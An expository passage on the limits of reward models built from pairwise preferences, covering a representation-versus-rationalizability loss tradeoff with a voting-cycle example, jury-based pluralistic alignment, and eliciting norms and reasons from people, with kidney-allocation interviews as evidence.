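A more detailed model does not remove the conflict. In most reward models, a language model turns a reply into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a final layer turns those numbers into a score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the avoidable part of the loss is the sum of two terms. One comes from different replies that share a representation and so must receive the same score. The other comes from pooled answers that no set of scores can reproduce.

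Their example is the voting cycle that three consistent people can produce, in which the first reply beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each by two to one. If the representation can't distinguish the first reply from the third, the model has to predict an even split between them. If it distinguishes all three, the scores must satisfy

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0

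but the log odds in the answers are ln 2 each and add up to about 2.08. The best the model can do is again to predict an even split for every pair. By the formulas in the paper, the avoidable loss is 0.057 per comparison of two different replies in both cases. A better representation has changed the cause of the failure without reducing it.

According to Dong and colleagues, richer representations tend to reduce the first term and increase the second. In their tests on real preferences about jokes, sushi and language models' answers, the sum of the two terms was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This result concerns a single shared score. Separate scores for each of the three people in the example would fit all their answers exactly.

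*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes modelling individual people's preferences and then holding an open vote among the models. The method learns a small set of basic reward functions and describes each person by the weight they give to each one. A jury of these personal models ranks several candidate replies, and a published voting rule picks the winner. When society's values shift, developers collect a few new comparisons and estimate new weights. In tests, the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. The voters were simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, so the tests leave open how well such models would represent real stakeholders. An explicit rule lets people see what they are disagreeing about, but if the answers used to build the models are unstable, the result of the vote will be unstable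 too.

### Reasons and norms instead of comparisons

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from values, norms and reasons, and that a ranking of options leaves out most of this content. Some values may also not be measurable on a single scale. They suggest that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as assistant or adviser, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

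The kidney interviews offer some support. Almost all participants said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should play no part in the decision. The comparisons they judged never mentioned these features, so an algorithm could not have learned to ignore them from any number of similar comparisons. A one-sentence written norm can rule them out. Norms can also set limits that no benefit outweighs, whereas a weighted sum allows every feature to be traded off against the others.

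Norms also have to be elicited, and the people who supply them have the same limited attention and knowledge as those who compare clips. The participant who said that working hours should not matter abandoned that norm by the second or third pair of patients. People who agree on a general principle can also disagree about how to apply it, as when annotators who all accept "helpful and honest" disagree about a novelist's manuscript. Deliberation can bring out considerations that people had missed, but a persuasive facilitator can lead them to a conclusion, much as the analyst led Mr Johnson to prefer A to C.

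Reasons have one practical advantage over bare choices, which is that people can test them against cases. An interviewer could show the participant both the rule about working hours and the choice that broke it, and ask which should stand. If the participant keeps the rule, the choice was a mistake by their own standard. If they keep the choice, they have found an exception that the developer needs to know about. Researchers could then bring the participant back a month later, with a different interviewer and new patients, to find out whether the revised rule reflects the participant's own view or the influence of the first conversation.
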